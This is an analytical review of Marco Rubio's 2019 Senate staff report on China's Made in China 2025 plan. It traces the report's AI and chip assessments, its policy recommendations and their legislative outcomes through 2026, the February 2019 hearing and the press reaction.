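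China had a plan for AI separate from MIC2025. The State Council issued it in July 2017, with goals up to 2030, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives it in English. Rubio's staff cite a newspaper feature whose title refers to China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, but their chapter never mentions the 2017 plan. AI still has its own policies, such as the "Artificial Intelligence+" document that the State Council (2025) published in August 2025. The results of MIC2025 are therefore a poor guide to whether China's AI policy worked.

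#### The gap in 2026

The best AI models are still American, but the Chinese ones are close behind. China has depended on foreign chips, and the Commission's staff think that the importance of computing power to AI has made China's effort to master the most advanced chips more urgent. China's success with older chips helps little, because AI mostly runs on advanced logic chips. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described China as behind in making those.

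The report's account of chips has held up much better than its indicators for AI. Its patent and paper counts correctly suggested that China would be a serious competitor, but they also seemed to put China ahead, and they did not measure computing power. China's shortage of domestically made chips turned out to be a more useful clue to where it would struggle, though the report never connected that shortage with AI.

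## What it recommended, how it was received and what became law

Rubio's staff at the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship devote about a sixth of their report to policy. Their defensive proposals come mostly from bills that members of Congress had already introduced. The staff often ask Congress only to "consider" their ideas on domestic investment and work.

| Recommendation | Vehicle in 2019 | Outcome by late 2026 |
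|---|---|---|
| Export controls on sensitive technology used in MIC2025 industries | Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act (S.2) | Bill died; the executive branch imposed chip controls from 2022 |
| Ban on majority Chinese purchases of US suppliers to those industries | S.2 | Bill died; case-by-case review of foreign purchases continued |
| Countervailing duties on MIC2025 goods | S.2 | Bill died; presidents relied on Section 301 tariffs |
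| End of the 1984 tax treaty with China | S.2 | Bill died; President Trump ordered a review of the treaty in 2025 |
| Office of Critical Technologies and Security | S.29 | Bill died |
| Delisting of companies that block audit inspections | Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, from the previous Congress | A later bill became law in 2020 |
| Permanent full expensing, extended to long-lived assets | None | Law in 2025 for equipment; temporary for factory buildings |
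| Immediate deduction of research costs | None | Law in 2025 for research done in the United States |
| Less favourable tax treatment of share buybacks | None | 1 percent tax, passed in 2022 |
| More use of small-business investment and research programmes | No new bill | Too general to score |
| Larger wage subsidy | None | Temporary expansion for 2021 only |
| Ban on most non-compete agreements | Freedom to Compete Act (S.124) | Bill died; a court struck down a similar regulation in 2024 |

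Congress enacted some version of five proposals, though the larger wage subsidy lasted only a year. Rubio was not the lead sponsor of any of those laws.

### The bills against China

Rubio wrote the Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act with Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat from Wisconsin. Under the bill, the US Trade Representative would have listed the industries and finished goods that received MIC2025 support, and other agencies would then have acted against them. The bill also included a ban on federal purchases from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act* (2019). Congress had already passed a similar ban in August 2018.

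The bill's section on countervailing duties was the most unusual. Normally an American industry must show that a foreign government subsidised particular firms or industries, and that the subsidised imports harm it or threaten to. Brad Setser explained at the February hearing why this is hard with China. A state investment fund looks like a subsidy, but the industry has to prove that the fund invested on non-commercial terms. It also has to single out one subsidy in an economy where nearly everything has some state support. The bill would have declared MIC2025 itself a countervailable subsidy and sped up the process. However, WTO rules require an investigation with evidence in each case, so China could have challenged the provision. The staff say their response uses tools that WTO membership gives the United States, but that description fits this part of the bill poorly.

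The tax sections dealt with China's currency. A government can hold its currency down, and so make its exports cheaper, by selling it and buying dollar assets such as US Treasury bonds. The bill would have made this more expensive by taxing the Chinese government's investment income in the United States. It would also have cancelled the 1984 treaty that lowers US tax on Chinese investors. But China had mostly held the yuan down in the early and mid-2000s. Setser testified that since 2014 it had more often intervened to stop the yuan from falling. The staff admit that the case for calling China a currency manipulator had weakened, and defend the taxes as a precaution.

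Rubio and Baldwin had first introduced the proposal on 21 August 2018, six months before the report came out, according to LegiScan's *Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act* (2018). In *U.S. Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin Introduce Legislation*, an announcement from Baldwin's office, they blamed Chinese competition for the loss of 2.4 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2008. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents manufacturing, farming and labour households, endorsed the bill. The 2019 version got no further than the February hearing. Senators reintroduced the bill in March 2021 (Congress Docket, *Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act*, 2021) and January 2023 (The Lobby News, *Fair Trade with China Enforcement Act*, 2023), but both times it went to the Finance Committee and died.

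Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the bill for a White House technology office on 4 January 2019, and the Senate sent it to the Homeland Security committee, according to ProPublica (2019). The office would have coordinated federal efforts to keep critical technology from countries that pose a security risk. According to the summary in AIP's *A bill to establish the Office of Critical Technologies and Security*, it would also have led the process of deciding which new technologies needed export controls. Congress had authorized those controls in a 2018 law.

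The Commerce Department later used export controls far more widely, without S.2. Its October 2022 rules restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to slow China's military modernisation, a national-security aim that the 2019 report largely set aside. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. But from 19 November 2026, a new rule required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These rules cover a narrow set of technologies chosen for their military and computing uses, whereas S.2 would have started from a list of ten industries that includes tractors and trains.

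### The delisting law

Of the laws passed after the report, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act most closely matches one of its proposals. American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, but China had kept them from fully inspecting Chinese auditors. More than 125 Chinese companies were listed in the United States, with a total value of about $960 billion in 2017. The staff recommended considering a 2018 House bill by Michael Conaway, a Texas Republican, that would have barred a company's shares from US exchanges after three straight years without inspections.

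The law that passed has the same three-year trigger. Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, sponsored it, according to the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo. The Senate passed it in May 2020, the House passed it unanimously on 2 December, and President Trump signed it on 18 December, according to Orrick's *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act Is Signed Into Law* (2021). Kennedy sat on Rubio's committee and attended the February hearing, though the transcript records no remarks by him. He may well have known about the report's proposal, but he could also have found the idea in Conaway's bill, which was public before the report.

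The threat of delisting led China to accept audit inspections. In December 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, formally found that China was blocking its inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then identified more than 170 companies with affected auditors, according to the National Law Review. China signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the inspectors in, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding that December. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* showed no such finding in effect in December 2025. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, observed inspections in Shanghai in October 2026. But Washington was scrutinizing the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

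Rubio's staff wanted the law because they hoped to protect American investors from unreliable accounts and objected to American money financing companies involved in MIC2025. Inspections help only with the first problem, since a Chinese company with properly inspected books can still raise money in New York. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott were still asking the SEC to restrict Chinese military companies' access to American capital, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026).

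### Taxes on investment and buybacks

The tax section partly criticizes the Republican tax law of 2017, which cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. The staff support the cut but call the law a possible "missed opportunity", because a company can use the money it saves to pay shareholders instead of investing it. Full expensing rewards only companies that invest, by letting them deduct the whole cost of an asset from taxable income in the year they buy it instead of over many years.

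A company that pays the 21 percent tax rate and buys a $1 million machine saves $210,000 in tax whether it deducts the price immediately, which is called full expensing, or over several years. If it spreads the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, the saving is worth about $184,000 today at a 7 percent annual discount rate. Full expensing is therefore worth an extra $26,000, or 2.6 percent of the price. For a $1 million building that the company would otherwise write off over 39 years, the gain is about $134,000, or 13 percent. The 2017 law allowed full expensing for equipment only temporarily and left out buildings, so the staff had good reason to ask that full expensing be made permanent and cover long-lived assets.

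The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 made full expensing permanent for equipment and extended it to factory buildings if construction starts before 2029. It also let companies once again immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. Since 2022, the 2017 law had required them to spread that cost over at least five years, as the staff had warned it would. Business groups and many Republicans had wanted these changes for years, and Rubio had left the Senate in January 2025 to become secretary of state.

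Full expensing is an odd main recommendation for a report that argues the government should choose which industries to support. It favours physical investment, but it treats a casino's slot machines the same way as a machine-tool maker's lathes, so even an opponent of industrial policy could vote for it.

The staff's more interventionist suggestion was to end the tax advantage that share buybacks have over dividends, or to tax buybacks more and spend the revenue on full expensing. In a buyback, a company pays out cash by buying its own shares. At a 20 percent tax rate, a shareholder who receives a $100 dividend owes $20. One who sells the company $100 of shares bought for $60 owes tax only on the $40 gain, or $8, and those who keep their shares owe nothing yet. The staff thought the effect on investment might vary by industry and type of firm.

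In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a law about energy, health care and the deficit, funded partly by a 1 percent tax on buybacks. Rubio and every other Republican senator voted against the law. In the example above, the company would pay an extra $1, so the buyback would still be taxed less than half as much as the dividend.

### Small businesses and workers

The small-business proposals are the vaguest, though small business was the subject the committee controlled. The staff praise the Small Business Investment Company programme, in which private funds invest in small firms using their own capital and government-guaranteed loans. These funds invested $5.73 billion in 1,077 businesses in 2017. Earlier, they had backed Apple, Intel and Tesla when those companies were young. The staff also praise the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small firms a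 fixed share of federal research money. They cite a study in which nearly $2.3 billion of Navy awards led to $44.3 billion of economic output, a return of 19 to 1.

The Navy commissioned that study of its own programme, and the ratio is hard to interpret because it measures output rather than profit, and some of the firms would have found other money and sold their products anyway. The three famous companies are weak evidence without a count of the failures. The witnesses at the hearing had more specific ideas. Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, pointed out that only 7.5 percent of loans in the government's main small-business lending programme went to manufacturers, while many went to businesses such as liquor stores, which have no foreign competition and would exist without the loans. Andrew Rush, whose company Made In Space had used research awards to develop 3D printers for the International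 Space Station, said the programme moved too slowly for many industries.

The staff proposed labour policies to keep people working as industries change. They suggested enlarging the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. Democrats expanded the credit for workers without children in 2021, but only for that year. The staff also supported Rubio's bill against non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most of these agreements in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect.

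### The hearing

At the hearing on 27 February, senators from both parties thanked Rubio for the report, and nobody in the transcript printed by the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship attacked the report's main conclusion. This support is weaker than it seems. The staff had already drawn on work by Setser and by Atkinson's think tank, so two of the four witnesses were partly reviewing their own ideas. None of the four opposed industrial policy, and Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican on the committee, is not listed as present.

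Atkinson agreed with the staff that laissez-faire and heavy-handed planning are not the only choices. He said every state governor, regardless of party, has an economic development strategy. Setser backed tighter screening of Chinese investment and wanted the government to start preparing trade cases against the industries in MIC2025 before their exports arrived. He also suggested matching China's export loans so that American firms could compete in other countries.

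Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, made the sharpest criticism. He said he had long favoured free markets but had watched foreign mercantilism nearly wipe out the American textile industry. He complained that the report documented everything China was doing but had "very little to suggest as to what we should do about it". This is a little unfair, since one chapter contains a dozen proposals, but an earlier version of the main bill had already died in the previous Congress, and several of the domestic ideas had no bill at all.

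In answer to a question from Romney, Atkinson described Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company accused of using technology stolen from the American firm Micron. It had received about $3 billion in subsidies for a new factory, but the US government had cut off its supply of American chipmaking equipment. Atkinson wanted to do the same to any company that very probably depended on large subsidies or stolen technology, and to bar such companies from American banking and securities markets. The case shows how quickly an equipment ban can hurt a chipmaker. It also shows the risk of punishing a company before trial, because a US judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of the theft in 2024.

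Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepted that America cannot avoid decisions about industrial policy. She preferred public research funding to tariffs, which she said effectively tax the American companies they are meant to protect. The staff partly answer this objection by treating tariffs as a way to enforce trade law, separate from economic development, and by noting that the trade deficit with China reached a record in September 2018 despite the new tariffs.

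Glaser also wanted the United States to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the Pacific trade agreement that Trump had left in 2017. Benjamin Cardin, the senior Democrat, objected that Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs had divided the United States from the allies it needed against China. Nearly all the proposals in the report's policy chapter are for the United States to act alone, though it mentions a clause in the new agreement with Canada and Mexico that discourages separate trade deals with China.

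The witnesses disagreed about which Chinese practice mattered most. Glaser cited a survey of American companies in China in which 53 percent wanted more transparent, predictable and fair regulation, while forced technology transfer ranked low. Atkinson replied that companies have reasons not to mention technology transfer in surveys. He had said earlier that a Chinese minister warned a large American company it would never sell anything in China again if it brought a WTO case. Both could be right, since a company may care most about getting into the market and give up its technology to get in.

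Rubio and several others feared that Trump would settle for Chinese promises to buy more soybeans and gas. The agreement signed in January 2020 also included commitments on intellectual property and technology transfer, but it largely failed to address China's subsidies. China then bought far less than it had promised.

### Press reaction and Rubio's later position

Early news coverage made the report look more like a new bill. Daniel Flatley of Bloomberg opened his article by writing that Rubio "is proposing legislation", though he explained further down that Rubio had already introduced the main bills. A photo caption in the *South China Morning Post* article *US Senator Marco Rubio proposes legislation to counter ‘Made in China 2025’*, by Xu Klein and Delaney, dated the legislation's introduction to that Tuesday, but Rubio had introduced it on 3 January.

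Conservative commentators were more interested in the report's philosophy. In his *National Review* article *Marco Rubio Wants a National Innovation Strategy*, Samuel Hammond (2019) welcomed the report as a rebuke to the libertarian idea that markets are neutral once government gets out of the way. He argued that America already had a default industrial policy that favoured software, drugs and finance at the expense of jobs for middle-skilled workers. He wanted permanent full expensing and more federal research as an alternative to Trump's protectionism. Hammond was already a sympathetic reader, and the staff cite his work on social insurance in their labour section.

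The Washington Free Beacon's *Made in China 2025, and Beijing's Bid to Become the Global Superpower* agreed with Rubio about manufacturing but called this "only a partial view". It described MIC2025 as part of Xi Jinping's wider effort, which also includes the military and culture, to replace the United States as the leading power. The staff had anticipated this complaint by pointing to the limits of their committee's jurisdiction.

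Rubio became more willing to use the term "industrial policy". He had distanced himself from it at the February hearing, but in a December 2019 speech at the National Defense University he called for an American industrial policy to compete with China. His office returned to the subject in its 2024 sequel to the report. He still voted against the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the largest American industrial policy programme for chips, saying it did too little to stop China from obtaining the research it funded.
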